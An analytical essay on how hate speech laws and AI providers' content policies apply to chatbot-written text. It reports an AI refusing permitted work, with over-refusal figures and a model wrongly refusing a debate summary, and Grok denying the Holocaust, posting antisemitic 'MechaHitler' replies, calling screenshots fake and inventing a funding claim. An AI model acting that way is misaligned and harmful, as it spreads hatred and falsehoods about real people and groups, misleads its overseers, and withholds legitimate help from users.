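The table covers text that an adult wrote without a chatbot and published online under their own name, to a general audience, with no violence expected. "Britain" here means England and Wales. The entries are predictions, not legal advice, because the actual wording of the text could change most of them.

The laws differ most clearly on Request A, since France and Germany have denial offences that fit it closely. Canada's offence also fits if the author wilfully promotes antisemitism, which a persuasive denial essay would usually suggest. The legality of Request B depends more on its tone and on who the minority is. Request C, the debate summary, is legally safe for much the same reason that Jersild's programme was.

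The racist dialogue in Request D is usually lawful as part of a novel, but calling something fiction does not protect everything in it. In *Lindon v. France* (2007), the Strasbourg court upheld the defamation convictions of a novelist and his publisher over passages about the politician Jean-Marie Le Pen. The French courts had asked whether the author really distanced himself from his characters' words. In India, a state government can order the seizure of a book that it believes promotes enmity or maliciously insults a religion.

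| Request | France | Germany | Britain | Canada | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Essay denying the gas chambers | Crime under Article 24 bis | Crime under section 130(3) | No denial offence; a crime if abusive or insulting and likely to stir up hatred of Jews, or if grossly offensive | Probably a crime, if it wilfully promotes antisemitism | Probably lawful; no denial offence |
| **B.** Post demanding a religious minority's expulsion | Probably a crime | Uncertain; a crime if it incites hatred or calls for arbitrary measures | Usually lawful unless threatening; riskier if it names Jews or Sikhs | Lawful unless it wilfully promotes extreme hatred | Probably a crime under section 196 or 197, with uneven enforcement |
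| **C.** Summary of arguments against a minority's legal claims | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, with some risk of a complaint |
| **D.** Dialogue for a racist character in a novel | Usually lawful if the novel does not promote the character's views | Usually lawful as art | Usually lawful | Usually lawful | Usually lawful, with some risk of a complaint or seizure |

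## Deciding whether hate speech law covers text a model writes on request

The verdicts so far on the four requests assume that a person wrote the text. When a chatbot writes it, several parties share that person's role. The user wants the text, the provider's model composes it, a deployer's website may display it, and someone may publish it. Whether an offence still applies depends on who satisfies each of its elements.

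### Speaker, intent, audience and target

Most of the European and Canadian offences require a speaker, an intention, communication to the public and a protected group as the target.

A model cannot be the speaker in law, because no court can fine or imprison it. A user who publishes the text usually counts as the speaker, since these offences punish publishing or distributing words and generally don't require the person to have written them. A deployer can also count if it displays the text under its own name. The provider is harder to classify, because its program generated the words but none of its staff had seen them.

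A user's prompt is often written evidence of intent, and someone who types "make people hate them" leaves prosecutors better evidence than most authors do. A deployer's instructions can also show intent. In 2024 Wired reported that the American social network Gab had instructed its chatbot Arya to treat the accepted history of the Holocaust as exaggerated, so any denial that followed was what the company had asked for. The provider of a general-purpose model knows only that some users will ask for hateful text, which does not normally amount to intending any particular reply to incite hatred. The provider's position is less clear under German law, where most offences require only conditional intent, meaning that a person sees a result is possible and accepts it. A provider that had received fifty reports of its model denying the Holocaust and changed nothing would be at greater legal risk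 than one whose model a user had just tricked in a new way.

Whether a text is communicated to the public depends on what happens after the model replies, so an essay can be lawful when the model writes it and become criminal when the user posts it.

The words of a text determine whom it targets, so it makes little difference who composed them. A chat record may even identify a target that the text doesn't name. One of Hoven and Witting's cases is a post about poisoned wells. If the person who posted it had asked a chatbot to attack Jews without naming them, the request would have shown prosecutors whom the post meant.

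### When the user publishes the text

The law is clearest when the user publishes. A French user who posts the denial essay in Request A has publicly contested a crime against humanity, and a chatbot's help with the prose is no defence. French courts convicted Julien Sanchez over comments other people had written on his page, so they are unlikely to excuse someone who chose to post a machine's words. In Germany the user could commit an offence before posting anything, because section 130 also covers producing inciting material in order to distribute it.

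A prosecutor might treat the provider as an accomplice. That generally requires the helper to know about the crime and mean to assist it, and a company that answers millions of requests automatically rarely knows about any one of them. German courts are also reluctant to convict someone whose ordinary business helps an offender, unless that person knew of the plan or the risk was very obvious. For example, a hardware shop does not aid a burglary by selling a crowbar. The comparison suits a model that writes a leaflet for a user who conceals its purpose. It is weaker if the user has announced a plan to hand the leaflet out at a school, and weaker still for a deployer that advertises a tool for writing racist posts.

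Hate speech law is harder to apply when text is published automatically. Suppose a local politician sets up a tool that writes and posts three messages a day about immigration, and stops reading them. One day the tool posts a demand that Muslims lose their citizenship. The politician has published it unintentionally, and neither the deployer nor the provider knew about it. A prosecutor's case would be much stronger if the politician heard complaints and left the post up, as Sanchez left up one of the comments on his page.

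### When only the user sees the reply

Most hate speech offences do not cover a text that only the requester sees. The French and German denial offences require a public statement, and Canada's law exempts private conversation. If a user in Lyon asks for the essay in Request A, reads it and closes the window, probably neither the user nor the provider has committed an offence.

Some laws also apply to speech that is not public. France punishes non-public incitement to hatred as a minor offence, with a fine of up to €1,500. German law treats giving inciting or denialist material to someone under 18 much like distributing it, so a provider that knows children use its chatbot cannot rely only on the conversation being private, although a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. England's law on grossly offensive messages does not require an audience. In *DPP v Collins* (2006), the House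 of Lords held that the sender commits the offence by sending the message, whether or not it offends the recipient. A literal reading could cover a user who types something grossly offensive to a chatbot, but prosecuting someone for a message that only a machine received would be a new use of the law.

The European Convention on Human Rights would not necessarily stop a country from extending its hate speech law to private text, since the European Court of Human Rights denied protection to a private letter by Hans-Jürgen Witzsch.

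It can also be unclear whether a chat is private. Some chatbots let users share a conversation through a link, and others reply inside group chats. The number of members is a poor guide to whether a group is private, as the German cases about police chat groups showed. A deployer that adds a sharing button or a group mode should assume that some replies are now more likely to count as published.

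### Grok's posts about Auschwitz

Grok's posts of November 2025 leave no doubt about publicity. Anybody on X could read them, and a great many people did.

On Monday 17 November, Grok replied in French beneath a post by a convicted Holocaust denier and neo-Nazi militant. LDH and SOS Racisme's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025) quotes the reply, which included, besides the claim about typhus, the claim that cyanide residues in the gas chambers were too slight for repeated killings. According to The Guardian's *French Authorities Investigate Alleged Holocaust Denial Posts on Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025), Grok also attributed the accepted history to one-sided education, a cultural taboo and laws against re-examining the evidence. In further posts it wrote of "lobbies" with too much power over the media and politics. The Independent reports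 that it also listed Jewish public figures. The first post stayed online for three days and had more than a million views by Wednesday evening. Grok backed down after the Auschwitz museum challenged it, but in at least one post it also claimed that the screenshots were fake.

The ministers who reported the posts called them "manifestly illegal". The two groups behind the criminal complaint were SOS Racisme and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), France's human rights league. They also reported the text to the police platform for illegal online content and to Arcom, the French regulator of online platforms. LDH's president, Nathalie Tehio, told The Guardian that the complaint was unusual because a chatbot had made the statements. She said Elon Musk's responsibility as X's owner was central because the platform was failing to remove even obviously illegal content.

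Prosecutors added the posts to an investigation that had begun for other reasons. The timeline in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that in January 2025 they received two complaints that X was manipulating its algorithm, one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel. On 3 February 2026 the Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's public prosecutor's office, announced a search of X's French premises. It summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the company's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and said it wanted X to comply with French law. X called the allegations baseless and denied wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a political attack.

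The United States government sided with X. Shortly before the interviews, The Wall Street Journal reported on a Justice Department letter refusing to help the French investigation. In the letter, the department accused France of using criminal law to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas", contrary to the First Amendment, as quoted in *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel, 2026). The prosecutor's office replied that it had no knowledge of the letter and that the French judiciary was independent. Musk stayed away from the interviews, as Turki (2026) reported in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*.

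On 6 May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris) opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. It listed nine groups of suspected offences, most of them about images of children, sexual deepfakes and personal data. The last was denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. The office asked the judges to place X Corp, xAI, their holding company, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that if they did not appear, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect. Musk's absence therefore does not end the case, but American non-cooperation could still hurt it, because much of the evidence about how xAI configured Grok is presumably in the United States.

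In June the child-protection association e-Enfance (2026) joined the proceedings as a civil party over the images of children, not the denial. In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book described in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). No court has yet decided whether anyone committed an offence through Grok's posts.

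The word "facilitated" leaves open who did the denying. It might be the militant whose post Grok answered, if Grok's reply helped him, or someone who ran Grok or X. French law on online publishing sets the order in which people must answer for a message. The director of publication comes first, if someone settled the message's content before it went online, followed by the author and then the "producer", the person who set up the service. French courts convicted Sanchez as a producer. Nobody approved Grok's reply in advance and no human wrote it, so the judges may have to determine who its producer was and what that person knew.

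The three days the posts stayed online could matter a great deal to that decision. French law protects people who promptly remove a contributor's message once they learn of it, and X's managers might claim this protection. But a contributor is normally an outsider, and X and xAI belonged to the same group. French law also generally exempts companies from liability under this scheme, so prosecutors would probably have to charge a person on the denial count. Yaccarino had left X in July 2025, four months before Grok posted about Auschwitz. That would leave Musk, and prosecutors would still have to connect him to posts he may not have known about when they appeared.

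### The Hamburg order

A German court has already held a chatbot's operator responsible for a false statement in a public post. In August 2025 Grok answered a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a large share of its funding came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money and sued xAI. Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) granted an interim injunction on 23 September, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

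The court first found that it had jurisdiction because Grok had written the post in German, under a German post, for German readers, about a German association. It then rejected the idea that readers would discount a statement because software had produced it. It reasoned that users would give Grok's answers particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. Finally, the court held xAI responsible for the account's statements because xAI operated the account and, by presenting the statements there, had made them its own.

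A court in the US state of Georgia took a very different view of how people read chatbots. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. The journalist soon found that this was false and published nothing. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the court ruled for the company, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. The two cases also differed in their setting, since Grok's output was public, while ChatGPT's went to one sceptical professional.

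The Hamburg reasoning carries over well to the question of who is speaking. A company that runs a public account for its chatbot would have trouble claiming that the hateful posts there are nobody's speech. The reasoning on jurisdiction also carries over, so a post written in German for German readers about a German minority could bring an American provider before a German court, at least in a civil case.

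The Hamburg order does not establish the intent needed for a criminal conviction. Campact wanted xAI to stop repeating a false statement, and a court can order that without finding anyone at fault. Under section 130, prosecutors would need to prove what a particular person knew and accepted, and Germany does not convict companies of crimes. The order is also weak authority because it came from a court of first instance, which acted urgently and without an oral hearing, and xAI had offered nothing to show that the claim was true.

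Civil law could nonetheless reach some hateful posts. In 1979 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a man with a Jewish grandfather could obtain a court order against posters calling the murder of the Jews a Zionist swindle, because such denial attacks everyone the Nazis would have persecuted as a Jew. Together with the Hamburg order, that decision gives a Jewish plaintiff a strong argument against a provider whose public chatbot posts Request A's essay in German. A claim over Request B would be harder to win, since a demand to expel people is not a factual claim that a court can find false, and one member of a large religious group may struggle to show a personal injury.

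Neither decision helps much with a private reply, because the Hamburg court relied on xAI's having presented the text on its own public account.

### American claims, immunity and protection

In the United States, hateful text is not in itself illegal, whoever writes it. But a provider can expect a lawsuit when its model produces speech in an unprotected category, such as a false accusation against a named person, or when someone claims that the product itself caused an injury.

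Online companies usually defend against such suits by citing section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The immunity does not cover anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

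A chatbot's maker seems to be partly responsible for the words its model composes. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023, during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, when he said that artificial intelligence can generate poetry and polemics that go beyond selecting other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have also denied that it protects generative AI. A provider could respond that the user supplied the request and that other people wrote the training data. This argument works best when the model changes the user's text least, as when a user pastes in a libel and asks for better spelling, because the accusation is still the user's. It is weaker when the model invents an accusation of embezzlement, because nobody else provided that claim.

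In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argue that AI companies should not have blanket immunity, and that whether immunity applies will depend on technical details, such as whether a system quotes a source or generates new text. They warn that courts could create odd design incentives. A company might, for example, have its model copy hateful passages from websites because a quotation is easier to defend than a paraphrase. They see many obstacles to liability even where immunity doesn't apply, including laws that require a state of mind no model has.

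Plaintiffs can try to avoid section 230 by suing over what the company itself did. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued Grok's maker, which SpaceX had bought in February, over sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk* reports that the states rely on consumer protection law and accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety and failing to install adequate safeguards. The company is suing at least two users for allegedly misusing Grok to make such images. A state would have a weaker case over hateful text because, unlike images of child abuse, it is mostly legal. A deployer would be more exposed if it advertised a "hate-free" chatbot and sold one that abused its users, since the claim would then be about a false promise.

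*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months in intense conversation with a character on the service. The company argued that a court could not hold it liable for speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a model should count. She also let product defect claims continue, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it.

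The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point. The ruling is an early decision by one trial judge, and its reasoning about products would be difficult to use against hateful text, because someone who sues over racist abuse written by a chatbot is usually complaining about the ideas. The complaint would be about design if, for example, the app kept sending the abuse to a child after his parents had blocked it.

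Scholars disagree about the question Conway left open. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the First Amendment should generally protect a model's output even though the model has no rights. They reason that its makers express something through how they train it, that users have a right to read what it writes, and that users who publish the result are speaking with its help. They accept the usual exceptions to First Amendment protection. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh argues that AI companies can be liable for defamation and that section 230 should not protect them.

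Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that when a model answers a question, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating. Salib reasons that the model's maker built a system that can produce almost any opinion, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. He adds that the user is no more the author of the answer than someone who asks a librarian a question is the author of the reply. This analogy is persuasive when the user asks an open question, but less so when the user dictates the argument, corrects several drafts and uses the model mainly to polish the English.

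The disagreement matters less for hate speech than Salib's title suggests. He accepts that the First Amendment still applies when a government regulates something other than speech in order to burden people's speaking or listening. A state that banned racist chatbot replies to keep residents from reading racist opinions would be doing this. Volokh's side would condemn the ban directly, and Salib would have reason to scrutinise it because of its purpose. They are more likely to disagree over a law that requires safety testing or limits instructions for making weapons.

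### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how large services manage risk, so it can apply without identifying a guilty speaker. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first chatbot in the law's strictest tier. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million over the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

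The search engine label fits ChatGPT's web search better than its other text generation. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. But a user who asks for Request B's post may get it without any search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could still come under the rules as a "related system", because a provider must also assess risks from related systems, but they treat the point as unsettled. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can in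 any case investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, where applicable, its related systems. The Commission shares supervision with Ireland's media regulator.

OpenAI will have to identify systemic risks in the EU and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections and fundamental rights. It will also have to pay for an independent audit every year, set up a separate compliance function and give approved researchers access to data about such risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The additional duties apply "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Some reports give an earlier date; PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), for example,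 gives the end of December 2026.

National law still largely decides whether a particular reply is illegal, so a private Holocaust denial essay that breaks no French or German law does not become illegal content because OpenAI's model wrote it. The risk assessment is broader, and OpenAI would have to consider how easily people could use ChatGPT to fill social networks with denial, or whether its search answers direct people to deniers' websites. It must also consider fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so a model that refused every student's question about Holocaust denial could also pose a risk. A researcher with access to the data could look for both problems.

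The law also protects hosts, companies that store what users provide, from liability for illegal content they do not know about. *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' inputs and custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users have configured for themselves. If this is right, OpenAI could claim this protection for a user's hateful instructions to a custom GPT, at least until it learned of them. But as with section 230, it is hard to say that the user provided the model's answer, because OpenAI's model composed it.

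European enforcement will face the same American opposition as the Grok investigation. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in its court challenge to a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act. The fine was based partly on a finding that X's blue checkmarks were deceptive. It was not for hate speech, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat hateful chatbot replies.

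### Where the law leaves a gap

Text written by a model can target a protected group just as text written by a person can, and it usually has a speaker too, either the user who posts it or, on the Hamburg court's reasoning, the company that runs the chatbot's public account. Responsibility is less clear when the deployer and provider are different companies. If a newspaper connects a provider's model to its comment section and the model posts something racist, the newspaper has presented the post as its own. It may try to recover its losses from the provider, but its success will depend mostly on their contract. A deployer that plans to let a model post in public should agree with the provider beforehand on who bears such losses, and keep the ability to delete posts quickly.

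The gap for private replies exists mainly because legislators chose to leave private conversation alone. That choice fits chatbots somewhat less well. A chatbot that denied the Holocaust to everybody who asked would resemble a public website, even though each user saw only their own replies. But the text does not exist until somebody requests it, and two users may get different answers. A prosecutor would have the best chance of getting such replies treated as public if a deployer had written the denial into the system prompt and advertised the chatbot to deniers. The comparison with a website is weak for a general-purpose model that sometimes complies with Request A.

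The most serious gap concerns intent. When a chatbot posts hatred that nobody requested, expected or read beforehand, there may be no person with the state of mind the offence requires. A court can order the post removed without proof of intent, and regulators can penalise a very large service under the Digital Services Act for managing such risks badly, but neither is a conviction for hate speech. The gap narrows once somebody complains, because people at the company then know what the model wrote and can decide whether to leave it up. A provider with a public chatbot therefore needs a record of when it received each complaint, who read it and how long the post stayed online.

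## Reading what companies' content policies allow

Most of the laws described so far do not punish a private request for hateful text, so what the user receives depends mainly on the provider's rules. Providers set out these rules in usage policies, which bind customers, and in specifications for the model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

Anyone judging a provider needs to read both its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. OpenAI's usage policies, which it rewrote in October 2025, mention hate only in a ban on "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", near a ban on threats and harassment. The Model Spec rules out most racist opinions, although the usage policies alone seem to let OpenAI's models write almost any of them.

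To work out which meaning of tolerance a policy follows, it helps to check whom it protects, what a text must do to violate it, which purposes it exempts, and whether it treats all groups and viewpoints alike. A company committed to restraint will usually set a high threshold for violations and say little about particular groups, while one committed to equal standing will usually name the groups and set the threshold well below calls for violence.

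### Whom the rules protect

OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, published on 27 October, bars hateful content aimed at "protected groups". It gives race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples and ends the list with "etc." The worked examples show that this "etc." has limits. The model can write an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that rules out parents, but it should leave out the words "no white people". American housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups, so OpenAI did not simply copy it.

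Other companies' policies range from a closed list of protected traits to no list. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) collected the terms of service and usage policies of eight AI companies in May and June 2025 for *"That Violates My Policies"*. Anthropic's usage policy named several traits and then added "any other identifying trait", which, read literally, includes being a landlord or supporting a football team. Google's policy prohibited hate speech without naming any group.

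The French company Mistral named only eight traits in its rule: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Because the list was closed, the rule clearly covered contempt for Dalits, which matters to a company with users in India, but not contempt for pensioners. But Mistral's separate terms of service had their own list, which ended in "etc.", so a customer who read both documents could not be sure whether contempt for pensioners was allowed.

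### What crosses the line

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec sets a low threshold, prohibiting "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes" a protected group even if the text does not urge anyone to act and is unlikely to cause harm. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who asks for all the reasons to put Christians in camps. The model should decline to advocate interning people for their religion, and may offer the history of religious persecution instead. Expulsion is similar enough to internment that the model would probably refuse Request B, the post demanding that a religious minority leave the country.

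This is a root rule, so neither a user nor a deployer can lift it, although either can lift the rule against ordinary abuse. A bald professor who asks for a roast should get jokes about baldness, but not jokes that demean the professor's race.

The hate rule does not fit well with OpenAI's account of what its hard rules are for. In its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI said these rules are mostly aimed at catastrophic risk, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command. A paragraph insulting Christians usually involves none of these, and it is lawful in the United States. The word "mostly" allows exceptions, but Waldron's argument about assurance would support the hate rule better than anything on OpenAI's list.

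Anthropic worded its 2025 policy around actions, forbidding customers to "incite, facilitate, or promote" violent extremism or "hateful behavior", and to promote discriminatory practices. Request B fits that wording easily, since expelling people for their religion is a discriminatory practice. Request A, the Holocaust-denial essay, fits less well, because it makes a claim about the past and need not recommend any action. A strict reader could still say it promotes hateful behaviour.

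A published rule may not reveal the threshold that staff apply. Meta's public policy for its Llama models prohibits harassing or threatening individuals and groups. In August 2025 Reuters described internal Meta standards for judging chatbot replies, which allowed its chatbots to "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". The standards permitted a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but not one that called Black people brainless monkeys. Meta confirmed that the standards were genuine and said it was revising them.

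Meta had therefore allowed content that demeans people but banned content that dehumanises them, whereas OpenAI forbids both. Dworkin's reply to Waldron also applies here. Competent propagandists seldom compare people to animals, so a rule that bans only dehumanising content would let them say nearly everything they want to say.

### Exempt purposes

The 2025 Model Spec lets a model discuss or depict hateful content from "an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or otherwise educational contexts, as long as it does not "endorse or legitimize" the content. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks to see propaganda calling an ethnic group "parasites" and to know why it is harmful. The model may quote an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s if it identifies the source as propaganda and explains the dehumanisation. Giving only the quotation and a date breaks the rule. Adding a disclaimer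 does not make it acceptable to write propaganda. Under the neighbouring rule on extremism, the model must not write a recruiting pamphlet for ISIS even if it adds that it disagrees.

Request C, the debate student's summary, should pass, but a cautious model might wrongly refuse it because of the word "legitimize". A good summary makes an argument look as reasonable as its supporters think it is, which could be mistaken for legitimizing it. A rule that prohibited only endorsement would make this mistake less likely.

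Fiction is harder to fit within the policy. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore explicitly exempts artistic contexts, but its rule on hateful content does not mention art. A racist character's dialogue is hardly objective, and it is educational only in a loose sense. A model could reasonably write the lines in Request D because they depict racism without endorsing it, but that depends on a generous reading of the exemption, which the novelist can't count on.

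The 2025 Model Spec has a separate exception that helps a novelist who already has a draft. A model should comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify or correct text the user has pasted in, even if it would refuse to write that text from scratch. It may not add new hateful material or fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, that many simpler tools can do the same work, and that content moderators need to classify such material. This reasoning is convincing for spelling and classification but weaker for translation, because translating an English denial essay into fluent German makes it more useful to someone who wants to publish it in Germany.

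Google had the broadest exemption in the 2025 collection. Its policy was that it "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The artistic exception could cover a novel, but the decision is left to Google, and a novelist cannot tell in advance what Google will decide.

### Equal treatment of groups and viewpoints

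OpenAI chose its examples to show that majorities are protected too: Christians in the request about camps and white people in the roommate advertisement. This answers the complaint, also made in President Trump's 2025 order on AI purchasing, that models protect some races and not others. A policy without such examples can still be even-handed, but users have to test the model to find out.

Protecting every group equally does not guarantee equal treatment for every opinion about those groups. In another example, OpenAI has the model write a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful, and add that it is criticising a practice and not condemning any religion. The example does not show how the model should respond if a user asks for the opposite paragraph. Major medical bodies reject the practice, which gives the model a factual reason to respond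 differently. But a religious user who got a refusal would see a company taking sides on a question that legislators still argue about.

The political rules in the 2025 Model Spec are more even-handed. A model may write persuasive political material for a broad audience on any side of any issue, but may not design messages to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. The usage policies then in force also prohibited political messaging at scale, which would have covered the user who wants fifty posts under invented names. All of these rules allow a general post arguing for lower immigration, but the hate rule prohibits the demand for expulsion.

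Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build biological weapons, and hate speech is not on it. For most other requests, Claude has to weigh considerations including creative expression, access to information, fair treatment and the safety of vulnerable groups. The constitution compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people across deep political divides, and Anthropic wants it to be able to make the strongest case for views it does not hold. Claude can therefore help with Requests C and D without a specific written exemption. But readers can predict less about a borderline request from the constitution than from OpenAI's rule.

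The table gives the operative wording on hateful content. The OpenAI row shows the October 2025 Model Spec, and the other rows show usage policies as they stood in May and June 2025.

| Provider | Protected groups | Threshold | Exempt purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Five named traits, then "etc." | Slurs, insults, language that "demeans or dehumanizes" | Critical, analytical or educational use; limited changes to the user's own text |
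| **Anthropic** | Named traits, then "any other identifying trait" | Inciting or promoting "hateful behavior"; promoting discriminatory practices | None stated |
| **Google** | None named | "Hatred or hate speech", undefined | Educational, documentary, scientific, artistic; substantial public benefit |
| **Meta** | No precise list | Harassing, threatening or bullying people or groups | None stated |
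| **Mistral** | Eight named traits | Promoting "hate or discrimination" | None stated |
| **xAI** | No hate speech rule | No hate speech rule | Not applicable |

### The 2025 review of hate speech policies

Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors work at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that wants companies to allow more speech. They judged the policies by the conditions in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: legality, a legitimate aim, and necessity. They regard the First Amendment as the strongest protection for speech but rejected it as a benchmark because it protects expression that many other democracies prohibit. They concede that the Covenant does not bind companies and that nobody has settled how its standards apply to private conversations.

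To assess legality, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues treated a detailed public policy as the equivalent of a law and checked whether it identified the protected groups, the reason for the restriction, the kind of hate it covered and any exempt users. They found that only Mistral defined the protected groups precisely enough. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral gave some detail about the kind of hate, on what the study calls a generous reading. No company gave a clear reason for restricting hate speech, and none exempted users such as journalists. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used very vague terms, banning content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar".

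xAI was the only company with no hate speech rule to assess. Its terms of service instead warned users that some features might produce "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". A warning of this kind tells users what to expect from the product and leaves them to decide whether to use it, which is restraint in nearly its pure form.

None of the seven companies with a rule stated a legitimate aim. The test for necessity was whether a company had considered its alternatives, chosen the one that least restricts speech and shown that it works. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI met all three conditions, based on their technical reports and public statements rather than their policies. Meta, for example, reported that its models' refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%.

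That is a lenient test of necessity, because a lower refusal rate shows that a company noticed over-refusal but not that its remaining restrictions protect anyone. By the study's own standard, the harder question is whether a ban on demeaning text reduces some harm that a narrower ban would not, and no company has published an answer.

The legality grades are stricter, and probably too strict for OpenAI. The review graded terms of service and usage policies, and OpenAI failed all four parts. OpenAI's Model Spec would have scored better than its usage policies because it names protected traits, describes the prohibited language and exempts educational uses, although it would still have lost marks for using "etc." The low grade does reflect a real fault in how OpenAI presents its rules, because users cannot be expected to know that the document about the model's behaviour is the more informative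 one.

### Changes since the review

The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* was already criticizing companies' policies mainly for vagueness in February 2024. It found that companies did not make clear whom their hate speech rules protected. Most still had not by the middle of 2025. Since then the companies have changed their specifications more than their definitions of hate.

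OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since October 2025. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. That change could affect the Holocaust-denial essay more than the hate rule does. Neither entry lists a change to the rule on hateful content, though both mention small unspecified edits.

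Infobae's account of the 29 October 2026 reorganisation does not mention a new hate speech rule either. OpenAI kept a provision that helps the student in Request C. It lets users explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it guesses they would like to hear it. Mowshowitz found that the new text puts more emphasis on privacy and obeying applicable laws in explaining the purpose of root rules. The October 2025 wording is therefore a good guide to OpenAI's position, but a lawyer or auditor who needs the exact words should compare it with the 2026 text.

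Anthropic narrowed its restrictions on political content in September 2025. It had banned lobbying and campaign material in general, and it now focuses on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting. In January 2026 it replaced its 2023 constitution, which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues had cited as evidence that Anthropic was committed to international human rights law. Anyone repeating their finding would need to check whether the new constitution makes the same commitment.

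xAI announced a ban on hate speech in July 2025, a few weeks after the study collected its terms. It did so in the middle of a scandal.

### How a rule becomes behaviour, and how Grok's went wrong

Staff have to interpret a policy's wording each time they turn it into training examples, scores for the model's answers, system prompts or filters. A trainer scoring replies, for example, has to decide whether a particular joke "demeans" a group, and two trainers may disagree.

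OpenAI tries to reduce this variation with short examples placed near difficult boundaries. It says it aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, so the gap between the text and the models is partly deliberate. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that when the company published the 2026 version of its Model Spec, it acknowledged that its current models did not fully reflect it. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible.

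Grok showed how quickly instructions can override what a model learned in training. On 8 July 2025 its account on X began posting antisemitic messages. An account with a Jewish-sounding surname had apparently celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and Grok, replying to posts about it, linked the surname to "anti-white" hatred. When asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. In other posts it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped the account from replying in text, and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X.

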